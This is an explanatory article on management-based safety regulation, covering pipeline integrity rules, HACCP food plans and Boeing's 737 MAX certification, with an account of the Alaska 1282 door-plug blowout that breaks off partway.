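# Management-based regulation in safety-critical industries and where it failed

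## What it means to regulate how a firm manages risk

Management-based regulation requires a firm to plan, run and review its own system for controlling safety risks. It does not prescribe the technical means the firm must use or the result it must achieve. An inspector mainly reads the firm's plan, judges whether it covers the subjects the rule lists, and checks whether people on the site follow it, rather than looking for a particular valve or taking a reading at a chimney. Governments regulate food processing, chemical plants, pipelines, offshore oil platforms, mines and railways partly in this way.

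Management-based regulation requires a firm to draw up an internal plan for identifying and monitoring risks, put protective procedures into effect, and document the changes it makes. Cary Coglianese and David Lazer set out the approach in a 2003 article, *Management-Based Regulation*. The definition here follows Coglianese and Crum's (2025) restatement in *Leashes, not guardrails*, which proposes regulating artificial intelligence the same way.

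In most schemes these duties form a loop that managers know as plan-do-check-act, or the Deming cycle. The firm works out what could go wrong and chooses its precautions (plan), puts them into practice (do), finds out whether they are working (check), and changes those that are not (act). Businesses use the same routine to improve quality and cut costs. Management-based regulation makes it a legal duty and directs it at harms that fall largely on other people. An accident therefore does not by itself put a firm in breach, but a firm that has never had an accident can be in breach if it has no plan, a poor plan, or a plan that nobody follows.

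Coglianese and Lazer distinguished management-based rules from older kinds by the stage of a firm's activity they regulate. A management-based rule applies when the firm plans. A prescriptive rule, which names the equipment a firm must use or the actions it must take, applies when the firm acts. A performance-based rule, which sets a measurable result, applies to the effects of those actions.

### Four rules for one leaking pipeline

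*Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018), a National Academies report by a 14-member expert committee, gives a fuller classification in the form of a grid. The US Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) sponsored the study to help it choose among types of regulation. Coglianese sat on the committee and the grid adapts his earlier work, so it does not independently confirm the 2003 article. The grid can still be judged by how well it sorts regulations.

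The National Academies chapter *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts rules into a grid using two distinctions. A rule can require an action (means) or a result (ends), and it can address one contributor to the harm (micro) or the harm as a whole (macro). Together, these distinctions give four types of rule, which the table applies to a pipeline that might leak.

| Type | Common name | The rule, for a pipeline | What breaks it |
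|---|---|---|---|
| Micro-means | Prescriptive rule | Inspect every mainline valve at least twice a year | A missed inspection |
| Micro-ends | Performance-based rule | The pipe must hold a stated pressure in a test | A pipe that fails the test |
| Macro-means | Management-based regulation | Write and follow a programme that identifies the threats to the line, ranks them, deals with them and evaluates the outcome | A missing, deficient or neglected programme |
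| Macro-ends | General duty | Do not let the pipeline leak | The leak |

The first three rows paraphrase actual requirements for American operators. The management-based one is PHMSA's integrity-management rule, which has applied to large oil and fuel pipelines since 2000 and later spread to gas. Federal pipeline law imposes no general duty to operate safely. Instead, operators are held responsible after an accident, through liability for oil spills and lawsuits by victims.

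Regulators combine these types, sometimes in a single rule. PHMSA requires every pipeline operator to run a public awareness programme, which is a management duty, but it also prescribes one part of the programme, a telephone service for people about to dig. A rule's type is also an imperfect guide to how much freedom it leaves firms. When the US Environmental Protection Agency cut one of its limits on engine emissions by nearly 90 percent in 2007, manufacturers were formally free to choose how to meet the new limit, but most had only one available technology that would do so.

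PHMSA calls its integrity-management rules "performance-based", and the National Academies committee found other professionals using the phrase the same way. Strictly, a performance-based rule sets a result that the firm has to reach. The integrity-management rules set none, so no operator has to show that its leaks have fallen. The two types of rule are easy to confuse because both leave the choice of equipment to the firm. The committee points out that management-based rules are prescriptive in the ordinary sense of the word. They prescribe how a firm manages itself, and an operator that could prove by some other route that its lines were the safest in the country would still have to write the programme. People who hear that a pipeline is under performance-based regulation will reasonably suppose that somebody measures how safe it is, when the regulator may have checked only the procedures.

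### How a HACCP plan works

The food industry has one of the clearest schemes of this type, called HACCP (hazard analysis and critical control points). Pillsbury developed it in the 1960s with NASA and the US Army for astronauts' meals. Testing enough of the finished food to be convincing would have used up much of the batch, so the developers controlled the production process instead. American regulators later made HACCP compulsory for seafood, meat and juice, as Coglianese and Nash note in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* (2006). Coglianese and Crum cite evidence that foodborne illness fell afterwards.

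Under the US Department of Agriculture's 1996 rule for meat and poultry, a plant that cooks chicken portions, for example, begins with a hazard analysis. It draws a flow chart of its process, from the delivery of raw meat to the dispatch of packed trays, and identifies the biological, chemical or physical hazards reasonably likely to occur at each step. These might include *Salmonella* in the raw chicken or metal from a worn blade.

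Next the plant identifies its critical control points, the steps at which it can prevent a hazard, remove it or reduce it to an acceptable level. Cooking is one, because it kills *Salmonella*. Chilling is another, because some bacteria form spores that survive cooking, and these bacteria can multiply if the meat cools slowly. Metal detection at the end of the line might be a third.

For each control point, the plant then sets its own critical limit, a value that separates safe from unsafe operation. For the oven, it might be 74 °C at the centre of the thickest piece. The plant must keep the evidence that supports the limit, and the limit must meet any standard the department has set.

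The next step is monitoring. The plan states who takes the temperature, how, and how often, and that worker records each reading. If a reading comes in at 70 °C, the plan must already set out what staff do. The rule requires them to hold back the affected chicken and either recook it or throw it away. It also requires them to find out why the oven ran cool, correct the problem and take steps to prevent it from happening again.

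The plant keeps the hazard analysis, the plan, the temperature logs and a record of every correction, and it reviews the relevant logs before the product ships. It also has to verify the system, for instance by calibrating the thermometers, and reassess the whole plan at least once a year. In terms of the loop, the hazard analysis and the limits are the planning, the logs and calibrations are the checking, and the corrections and the yearly reassessment are the acting.

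The department does not approve the plan beforehand. Its inspectors compare the plan with the rule, the logs with the plan, and both with what they see on the plant floor. They can find the system inadequate if staff skip tasks in the plan, nobody corrects a deviation, records are missing, or contaminated food leaves the plant. The last ground is the only part of the rule that concerns a result rather than a process.

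Every later step depends on the first. If the plant overlooks a hazard, that hazard gets no control point, no limit and no log, and the food can be dangerous even if the paperwork for every other hazard is perfect. An inspector who only compares the logs with the plan will not notice the omission, so somebody has to know enough about cooking chicken to see what the plan leaves out.

### When the approach should work better than the alternatives

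Coglianese and Lazer argue for management-based regulation where two other approaches won't work. The first, requiring the same precaution of every firm, works when firms are much alike. The second, setting a limit and letting firms meet it in their own ways, works when the regulator can measure the harm or something close to it. Management-based regulation also requires that firms know more about their own risks than the regulator does. It leaves decisions to "those who possess the most information about risks and potential control methods", in the words of the 2003 article quoted by Coglianese and Nash.

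Pipelines fit the description fairly well. According to the National Academies committee, about 600 American companies own pipelines for oil and other hazardous liquids. The dozen largest operate lines across the country, while about 80 percent of operators own less than 200 miles each. The inspection devices that travel inside newer lines cannot pass through some older ones because of their shape, and some city gas systems still contain iron pipe. Few detailed precautions would make sense for all of these pipelines.

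Results are hard to measure because the worst ones are rare. From 2006 to 2015, the United States averaged 33 pipeline failures a year that killed someone or put someone in hospital, on a network of about 2.9 million miles. If these failures were spread evenly, which they certainly are not, there would be one a year for every 88,000 miles, and an operator with 200 miles of pipe could expect one about every 440 years. A regulator can learn almost nothing from such an operator's clean record. Regulators can instead set limits on intermediate results, such as the strength of a pipe under test, but the committee warns that they may be tempted to regulate whatever is easy to measure, even if it contributes little to disasters.

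The people who run a site have the best chance of spotting how faults there might interact. PHMSA justified its first integrity-management rule by observing that many accidents combine several causes, such as a mechanical failure, old excavation damage, a design error and an operator's mistake. The committee connects this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's account of "normal accidents", in which small faults, each harmless alone, combine in a way that nobody foresaw and defeat the safety devices. A rule about valves does not address these interactions, which differ from site to site.

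Coglianese and Nash, who drew their article from a Harvard conference on environmental management, offer an economic reason why a firm would use its knowledge for the public's benefit. Searching for ways to reduce a risk costs money, and managers who do not know whether they will find anything worthwhile may never look, even though some improvements would pay for themselves. If a rule requires the search, the firm then has its own financial reasons to adopt those improvements. This is plausible, but it covers only precautions that save the firm at least as much as they cost. Many of those at the conference doubted that planning requirements alone would bring about large capital investments, and several expected firms without adequate incentives to treat planning as a formality. A firm might, for example, list an expensive safeguard against a rare disaster in its plan and then decline to buy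 it.

Coglianese and Lazer acknowledged in 2003 that the conditions that prevent a regulator from writing a good prescriptive or performance-based rule also make it hard to tell good management from bad. An agency that does not know which precautions a plant needs has little basis for judging that the plant's own list is too short.

State pipeline inspectors told the National Academies committee that they struggled to judge the quality of integrity programmes when they lacked training in auditing. For local gas systems, PHMSA gave them an 11-page form that is essentially a checklist for confirming that the documents exist, whereas the manual for large interstate pipelines runs to 132 pages. Canada's federal regulator reported that auditing one company's management programmes took nearly a year with its existing staff.

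The assumption that firms know best can also fail. When PHMSA extended its rule to local gas distributors, it reached hundreds of small utilities with few engineers, many of which said they would prefer specific instructions. PHMSA supported the development of SHRIMP, a program that asks a utility questions, much as tax software does, then ranks its risks and proposes responses. This help may well be sensible, but it puts the expertise in the software, while this kind of rule was justified on the grounds that the firm had the expertise. The committee therefore treats capacity in both firms and regulators as a precondition, and advises a regulator that cannot create it to expect less from the approach.

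### What the drafter of a rule has to decide

Two management-based rules can require very different things of a firm. Coglianese and Lazer treated the main design choices as part of the theory, and later literature has added to them.

A rule can require firms only to plan. In Massachusetts, manufacturers that use large amounts of toxic chemicals must draw up plans to use less, but may decide whether to carry them out. HACCP and the integrity-management rules require firms both to plan and to carry out their plans. The Massachusetts version depends heavily on the economic argument, since it works only if firms find measures in their plans that they want to take.

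Regulators must also decide whether to require approval of a firm's plan before work begins. Offshore operators in Britain and Norway must first satisfy the regulator that their safety plans rest on rigorous analysis, whereas American pipeline operators keep their programmes on file for inspection. Advance review lets the regulator reject a bad plan before anyone relies on it. It also requires a large staff with expertise in the industry, because operators are waiting for the decision. The National Academies committee suggests that PHMSA's lighter arrangement may reflect the staff it can hire.

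Regulators have taken opposite approaches to how much detail to require. PHMSA began with broad headings and has been adding specifics, such as how operators should validate their risk models, after concluding that some operators did not know what the rule required. The British and Norwegian regulators have deliberately avoided adding detail because they fear that operators who receive too much direction will stop thinking for themselves. Both concerns are reasonable, and there may be no level of detail that resolves both, because vague rules make it easy to write vague plans and very detailed rules reduce planning to filling in boxes.

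The drafter also has to specify what records the firm keeps, who may see them, whether government inspectors or private auditors audit the system, and how often they do so. A management duty can also include a measurable result. The US juice rule requires a HACCP plan that includes a treatment, chosen by the processor, that cuts the most resistant relevant microbe 100,000-fold. Where regulators can find such a number, they no longer have to rely only on their opinion of the plan.

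### Arrangements that resemble it

Voluntary self-regulation may involve an identical management system, but the law doesn't require it. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, makes its Responsible Care programme a condition of membership, and a company that objects can leave. Under delegated certification, the government writes the standards but authorises a manufacturer's own staff to do part of the inspector's job by finding that a product meets them. An internal model is a bank's own statistical model of its risks. The bank uses it to calculate how much capital regulators require it to hold, so the bank's own estimate determines the size of its legal obligation.

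All of these arrangements trust a firm with something that a regulator might have done, but the well-known failures are not all evidence against the same arrangement. The crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019 bear mainly on delegated certification, and the trading losses of large banks on internal models. When the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, safety management systems were still voluntary for American offshore operators, and the rule that made them compulsory came about six months later. The railway whose runaway oil train destroyed the centre of Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, in 2013 was already legally required to have a safety management system.

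## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An American airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The government writes the airworthiness standards, including how an aircraft must handle near a stall and how its warnings must work. The manufacturer produces analyses and test results to show that its design meets each standard. Someone must then examine this evidence and decide whether the design complies, a decision the FAA calls a finding of compliance. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees make many of these findings on the FAA's behalf.

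Federal agencies relied on private individuals to help inspect and test aircraft in the 1920s, before the FAA existed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). In the 1940s they began appointing engineers at manufacturers to approve parts of the work. The current programme, the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), dates from a 2005 rule. It gives the authority to a company, which exercises it through a unit of its own staff. By March 2021, 13 companies could certify their own designs under the ODA. Boeing also had authority over the separate certificates for its production lines and for each finished aircraft.

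### Who makes the finding

During the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing selected and paid the members of its ODA unit. A unit member is supposed to represent the FAA when making a finding, and the FAA describes such people as "legally distinct from" their employers. But they still had Boeing managers and colleagues, and they worked alongside a programme with a delivery schedule.

The FAA decides which findings to delegate and which to keep for its own engineers. It can reverse a unit member's decision and can withdraw a company's authority at any time. Its stated policy is to delegate routine, well-established tasks so that its limited staff can concentrate on safety-critical questions and new technology. But to apply this policy, the FAA has to know which parts of a design are new or critical, and it learns much of this from the company. A manufacturer can therefore influence who examines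 a new system by describing it as a small addition to an old one.

The FAA has few people for certification work. The Congressional Research Service counted about 1,350 staff in the FAA's certification service in 2021, overseeing about 1,600 manufacturers. The largest certification office, in Seattle, had about 40 employees and dealt mainly with Boeing's airliners.

### MCAS and the two crashes

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Both aircraft were nearly new 737 MAXs. On both flights, a faulty sensor caused flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots could not recover. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, following China, the European Union and Canada, and kept it grounded for 20 months.

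The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). Boeing had applied in 2012 to certify the MAX as an amended version of the 737, which the FAA first certified in 1967. The new model had larger engines in a different position, which changed how the aircraft handled. After the crashes the FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that without extra software the MAX risked failing the FAA's handling standards at high speed. Boeing therefore added MCAS to comply with a product standard. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the surface at the tail that tilts the nose up or down, without any command from the pilot. This altered the force that the pilot felt in the control column during a tight turn.

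Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also handled unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. In March 2016, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. The panel's chairman, Christopher Hart, said MCAS had changed "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

MCAS relied on only one of the 737's two angle-of-attack sensors, which sit on either side of the fuselage and measure the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS would push the nose down in ordinary flight, and it could do so again after the pilot corrected it. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the two managers who approved the redesign, later told congressional investigators that he had not known about the single sensor or the repeated activation. The House Transportation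 Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, reports that Teal relied on the advice of engineers he did not directly supervise.

### The hazard rating and the four-second pilot

Aircraft designers classify each possible failure by the severity of its effects, and more severe failures must be less likely. Boeing's safety assessment classified an MCAS failure as "hazardous", one class below "catastrophic", which required its probability to be no more than about one in ten million (10⁻⁷) per flight hour.

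The Joint Authorities Technical Review questioned how Boeing reached this number. Boeing multiplied the probability that the system would fail by the probability that the aircraft would be flying in the relevant part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres, which it assumed was one in a thousand (10⁻³). The system itself then needed a failure probability of only one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴) for the product to be 10⁻⁷. The panel observed that this was not standard industry practice. Boeing had taken the one-in-a-thousand factor from FAA guidance that, in the panel's view, is meant to help engineers choose flight tests.

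The rating also depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond. FAA guidance often allows one second for a pilot to recognise a malfunction and three more to react. The guidance tells test pilots how long to wait before they recover the aircraft, but manufacturers had come to assume that airline pilots would respond within the same times. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, and Boeing assumed that a pilot could easily overcome that much movement.

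The panel found no study that supported the four seconds. The three-second part dates from decades ago, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. In a NASA study, working airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event, and research on private pilots found delays of many seconds and sometimes minutes. Under the guidance, a manufacturer had to justify its assumption only if it claimed that pilots would recognise a fault in less than one second.

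Boeing had its own evidence that pilots might respond more slowly than it assumed. In November 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". Ten seconds gives the stabiliser two and a half times as long to move as the four seconds Boeing assumed. A single simulator session cannot establish how long pilots typically take, but it was a good reason to run more. The panel found that nobody had designed tests to examine the human factors of MCAS, meaning how pilots would interact with the system.

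Three airline crews faced the fault. The first flew the Lion Air aircraft the day before it crashed, and regained control after a third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, told them to cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The other two crews died with their passengers. The House committee acknowledged allegations of poor maintenance at both airlines, and a mechanic had just installed a refurbished sensor on the Lion Air aircraft. These facts help explain why the sensors failed or why the crews were unprepared, but not why one bad sensor could put an airliner into a dive.

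### What Boeing knew and what reached the FAA

The House committee reconstructed the certification from some 600,000 pages of records and about two dozen interviews. It found several occasions when Boeing staff, including members of the ODA unit, had information the FAA lacked about MCAS or a related warning.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot takes over ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator. At least four unit members come to know of it. | The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. |
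| June 2013 | Staff plan to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. A unit member agrees. | The committee had no evidence that the unit member told the FAA. |
| March 2016 | Managers approve the more powerful MCAS. | Flight-test staff know. Certification engineers and the staff who approve pilot training do not. |
| June 2016 | A unit member raises concerns about MCAS after a test flight, including its vulnerability to false sensor readings. Colleagues discount them. | The unit member does not pass the concerns on. |
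| August 2017 | Boeing finds that a warning of disagreement between the two sensors does not work on most MAXs. A unit member accepts a plan to fix it in 2020. | Boeing does not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash. |

The June 2013 decision bears most directly on how delegation works, because the FAA reserves its own engineers for what is new and critical, and Boeing had a motive to make a new function look familiar. According to the minutes, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing therefore planned to describe it to outsiders as part of the speed trim system, which earlier 737s already had.

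Boeing had a financial reason to limit pilot training for the MAX. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million on each plane if the FAA required pilots of the previous 737 to train in a simulator. Southwest had ordered 200 aircraft and held options on 191 more, so the discount could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

On 30 March 2016, within hours of the MCAS redesign's approval, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not know about the redesign and learned of it only after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

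FAA employees involved in flight tests knew that Boeing had redesigned MCAS, according to a 2020 timeline by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, reported by Courthouse News. The FAA's certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training told the inspector general that they had not known. The FAA had therefore failed to pass the information to the staff who needed it. The inspector general also found that Boeing never submitted certification documents describing the increase in MCAS's power, as AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020) reported.

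The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar view. Boeing had given information about MCAS in fragments to groups at the FAA that had little contact with one another. After two weeks with the certification documents, the panel's specialists believed that if the agency's technical staff had fully understood the system, they would probably have demanded a formal review of this unusual use of the stabiliser. The specialists thought such a review would probably have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, the surface that a pilot moves by pulling on the control column.

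The rules for updating old designs made the omission easier. Under the Changed Product Rule, the FAA assesses the parts of an aircraft that have changed and the parts that those changes affect. The rule did not require a review of unchanged parts that affected changed ones. Boeing had not altered the angle-of-attack sensors, so they fell outside the review, even though a false reading from one of them could now move the tail.

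According to the House committee, Boeing did not re-evaluate MCAS after the 2016 redesign or analyse what would happen if one or more components failed. One unit member had already asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. In June 2016 another Boeing engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue, and a colleague replied that it was not, although a pilot who fought the system could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position. When the FAA reviewed the aircraft before allowing it to fly again, its list of safety issues began with the reliance on a single sensor, repeated MCAS commands, the system's power over the stabiliser and the crew's response (FAA, 2022). People at Boeing had raised at least the first two of these issues before the FAA certified the aircraft.

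### Pressure on the unit members

Boeing surveyed its unit members in 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification, and a whistleblower gave the results to the House committee. Of the respondents, 39 percent perceived "undue pressure" and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA ran a survey from May to July 2021, more than two years after the second crash. Levin reported in *Boeing employees' safety independence is under scrutiny by FAA* that 35 percent raised conflicts of interest or a lack of independence.

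These percentages measure perceptions, and the two surveys asked different questions, so the fall from 39 to 35 percent does not establish a trend. Respondents may also differ from nonrespondents, though interest seems to have been high. Aviation Week's *Survey Highlights Issues Within Boeing's Delegated Workforce* reports a 60 percent response rate for Boeing's 2019 survey, against the 30 to 40 percent that one specialist considers typical. Boeing did not release its full results. Still, it is troubling that about a third of the people exercising the government's authority reported such problems in both surveys.

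The FAA had some evidence of actual interference. It proposed a $1.07 million penalty because employees in two ODA units had reported to managers outside the approved structure between November 2017 and July 2019, and because Boeing had put undue pressure on unit members or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the case concerned Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina. It is therefore evidence of interference at Boeing, but not of any effect on MCAS. For the MAX, the Joint Authorities Technical Review noted reported signs of undue pressure on ODA engineers.

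The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, which audits the FAA, concluded in 2021 that the structure of Boeing's unit did not ensure that its members were adequately independent. It also found that the FAA's engineers were struggling to balance certifying aircraft with supervising the unit. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that unit members also had conflicting duties.

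Pressure is only part of the explanation. The House committee documented four instances in which unit members failed to represent the FAA's interests on the MAX, but conceded that not all of them broke a rule. Boeing told the committee that it had no obligation to give the FAA the internal documents that recorded the ten-second test. A unit member's task was to determine whether a design met the standards, and even a member under no pressure could do that without telling the FAA something it needed to know.

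### How much of its own work Boeing certified

Critics of delegation often say that Boeing certified 96 percent of its own work. The figure appears to come from a July 2019 *New York Times* article, which attributed it to an unnamed agency official. It describes Boeing's certification work as a whole by 2018, the year after the FAA certified the MAX, so it does not measure the share of the MAX's design that Boeing approved. The word "work" could also refer to tasks, documents or hours, and the figure is of little use without knowing which.

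The DOT inspector general found that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87 percent of the MAX's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS, as Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reported. Brookings' *Boeing crisis illustrates risks of delegated regulatory authority* cites a 2013 government report that put the share of certification tasks performed by people outside the FAA at over 90 percent. That figure covers more than one company and predates most of the work on the MAX.

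The delegated 87 percent included MCAS. According to Brookings, Boeing employees did virtually all of the analysis of the system, and two FAA employees who were relatively unfamiliar with such systems reviewed it. These facts are more useful than the percentages, which don't show that the FAA delegated too much. An airliner requires a vast number of routine findings, and the FAA could safely leave nearly all of them to competent engineers at the company.

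### The case for delegation

The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that "the extent of delegation does not in itself compromise safety", provided that the regulator is engaged and supervises the work adequately. It noted that most of the world's aviation authorities delegate to gain expertise they lack. On the MAX, the FAA involved too few specialists, and some engineers in its Boeing office had limited experience of key technical features. The FAA commissioned the panel and had members on it, which might have inclined it to protect the agency's methods, but most of the participating authorities were foreign, and the panel criticised the FAA freely on other points.

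The system's safety record also supports delegation. Hart's letter to the FAA cited a five-year worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and a single passenger death on American airlines in more than ten years. Manufacturers had used some form of delegation throughout. These figures do not separate the effect of delegation from the effects of better engines, training and air traffic control, but they make it hard to argue that delegation is reckless in general.

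Company staff are not necessarily more lenient than officials. When the FAA (2023) examined delays in its certification process, it recorded a perception among applicants that ODA units were stricter than FAA engineers had been. This is weak evidence, because applicants have an interest in complaining about strictness. The MAX provides better evidence that the expertise was in the company. Boeing's unit members asked about the single sensor in 2015 and about false readings in 2016, and an FAA engineer who knew the aircraft less well might have missed both.

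The FAA also made poor decisions on matters it had not delegated. It accepted an argument about cost and practicality and allowed Boeing to build the MAX without a modern crew-alerting system, which ranks warnings when pilots face several at once. It also let Boeing remove MCAS from the manual. The House committee found that FAA managers had overruled their own experts in Boeing's favour, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. In a draft internal survey, 49 percent of responding FAA safety staff believed that the agency would not address safety concerns, and 34 percent said fear of retribution was a reason employees do not report them.

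Majority staff of the Senate Commerce Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had inappropriately influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, even though the tests were part of a recertification under worldwide scrutiny. If this is right, having the government make a finding instead of the company does less to secure independence than critics of delegation suppose.

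Brookings offers a more limited criticism, which fits the evidence better. It argues that delegation is likely to go wrong when a company has reasons to withhold information, when the subject is too complex for the agency's existing staff to monitor, and when the company has political influence over the agency. All three conditions held for the MAX. Some economists would expect aircraft makers to police themselves anyway, because crashes come soon after the mistake and investigators can usually trace the cause. Boeing had that incentive and still cut corners, apparently because competition from Airbus was an immediate threat and a crash seemed unlikely.

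Sam Graves and Garret Graves, senior Republicans on the House committee, responded to the 2020 timeline in a statement published by AJOT. They said the FAA had followed its process and that its decisions rested on assumptions the agency and Boeing now had to re-evaluate. The inspector general agreed in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process. The assumption about pilots was clearly wrong, but someone at Boeing had seen it fail in a simulator more than four years before the FAA issued the certificate. A good process would have brought that result to the person deciding whether to rely on the assumption.

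### What Congress changed in 2020

Congress had been pushing the FAA to delegate more. A law of October 2018, the month of the Lion Air crash, directed the agency to reduce delays and make full use of its power to delegate. In December 2020 Congress repealed two of that law's main provisions on delegation and passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act.

Several of the Act's provisions concern the independence of unit members. The Act makes it unlawful for a company to interfere with their duties by putting undue pressure on them or giving them conflicting work. Since January 2022, a manufacturer has needed the FAA's approval for each person it adds to its unit. The FAA must also assign its own safety advisers to work with the units. A later FAA notice, which AirInsight described, sets out procedures to prevent interference and ensure that unit members can speak freely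 to the agency.

Other provisions address what the FAA failed to learn about MCAS. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information about large airliners, including details of any system that changes the flight path without a crew command. The FAA may not delegate findings on a critical design feature until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will behave. The Act also orders a review of the rules on changed products and requires manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are documented routines for finding and controlling hazards. These systems were previously voluntary for manufacturers.

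These changes match the failures closely, but they had not removed the pressure by 2024. The Act required an FAA expert panel to examine companies' ODA units. The panel reviewed more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents and held over 250 interviews. Some interviewees, including unit members, doubted that Boeing's reporting systems would protect people from retaliation. The panel made 53 recommendations, 44 of them to Boeing alone, and the FAA accepted them all in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

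The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found that the FAA was still having difficulty with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's factories. A door plug fitted there without its bolts had blown out of a MAX in January 2024. The inspector general urged the FAA to set measurable criteria for Boeing to meet before regaining delegated authority. The FAA agreed to do so by 30 September 2025, but the Senate Commerce Committee pointed out in a letter that this was six months after the agency was due to decide whether to renew Boeing's ODA as a whole.

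### How far this was a failure of management-based regulation

Certification held the MAX to detailed government standards for the product itself, unlike a purely management-based scheme. Boeing could not write its own standard for handling near a stall or obtain a certificate by producing a good plan. It did control much of the evidence and many of the findings of compliance. The crashes are therefore poor evidence about management-based rules, but much better evidence about who should judge compliance with any kind of rule.

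The fault lay partly in the standards themselves, not only in how Boeing's staff applied them. No study supported the four-second assumption, and the rule on changed products let an old sensor escape attention. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to re-examine the MAX's compliance with three regulations, but it did not conclude that the aircraft had broken them. The House committee noted that both Boeing and the FAA still regarded the certification as compliant, and took this as proof that the system needed repair. Some Boeing engineers told the panel that their work was to meet individual requirements, without necessarily knowing what danger each one was meant to prevent. This is a familiar weakness of detailed product rules and one reason regulators turn to management-based ones.

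Both approaches still depend on what the firm chooses to reveal. The FAA's engineers could not examine a redesign that nobody had described to them, just as a food inspector could not check a hazard missing from the plant's plan. The FAA had also begun to use companies' safety management systems to decide where to direct its inspections, so delegation at Boeing was never wholly separate from the management-based approach. Anyone who proposes letting firms assess their own risks has to explain how bad news will reach the regulator. The MAX shows that such news can easily stop inside the company, even when some of the people who have it are legally acting for the government.

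The international panel nevertheless recommended more attention to management. It wanted manufacturers to have a safety function independent of their designers, and suggested a safety management system as one way to create it. A management-based rule would have required Boeing to set and follow a procedure for reassessing a system whenever its power increased. Boeing made no such reassessment of MCAS in 2016. An inspector with no knowledge of stabilisers could have discovered this by asking for a record of one.

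## Required management systems that were not followed: Boeing's factory and Lac-Mégantic

The FAA certifies an airliner's design once, but a company also needs a production certificate to build copies of it, and to hold one it must run a quality system. The regulation, 14 CFR 21.137, is management-based because it lists the subjects the system must cover and leaves the procedures to the manufacturer. The subjects include control of manufacturing and suppliers, inspection, handling of parts that do not match the design, corrective action, record-keeping and internal audits. The manufacturer sets out its procedures in a quality manual for the FAA's approval and then has to follow them.

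Boeing's 737 factory in Renton, Washington, is therefore a closer test of management-based regulation than the certification of MCAS, the software behind the two MAX crashes. The Montreal, Maine & Atlantic Railway (MMA), which owned the line through Lac-Mégantic, is a closer test too. It had a legal duty to run a safety management system.

### A door plug without bolts

On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of a nearly new 737 MAX as Alaska Airlines flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage that some airlines use for an extra exit. The two seats nearest the hole were empty. Seven passengers and a flight attendant suffered minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely with all 177 people on board.

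The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the four bolts that should have stopped the door plug from sliding upward were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft (*In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, 2025). The plug moved upward by fractions of an inch during earlier flights and came free on Flight 1282.

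The bolts were in place when the fuselage reached Renton on 31 August 2023. The next day, Boeing staff found five faulty rivets in the frame beside the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, was responsible for replacing them. A Spirit contractor recorded on 6 September that he had replaced them, but Boeing's inspectors found that someone had merely painted over them. According to Spirit, the contractor had confused the aircraft with another. Spirit then declared the damage acceptable, but Boeing overruled it, so Boeing's quality system was working up to this point.

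Spirit's mechanics could not reach the rivets until someone took out the bolts and opened the plug. Only Boeing staff could do this, and Boeing's procedure required them to create a removal record, an entry in the factory's computer system showing that someone has disturbed a finished installation. The record cancels the earlier inspection approvals, lists the steps for putting everything back, and specifies who must sign for each step, ending with a quality inspector. On 17 September, someone noted in the factory's tracking log that staff would have to create a removal record before any removal.

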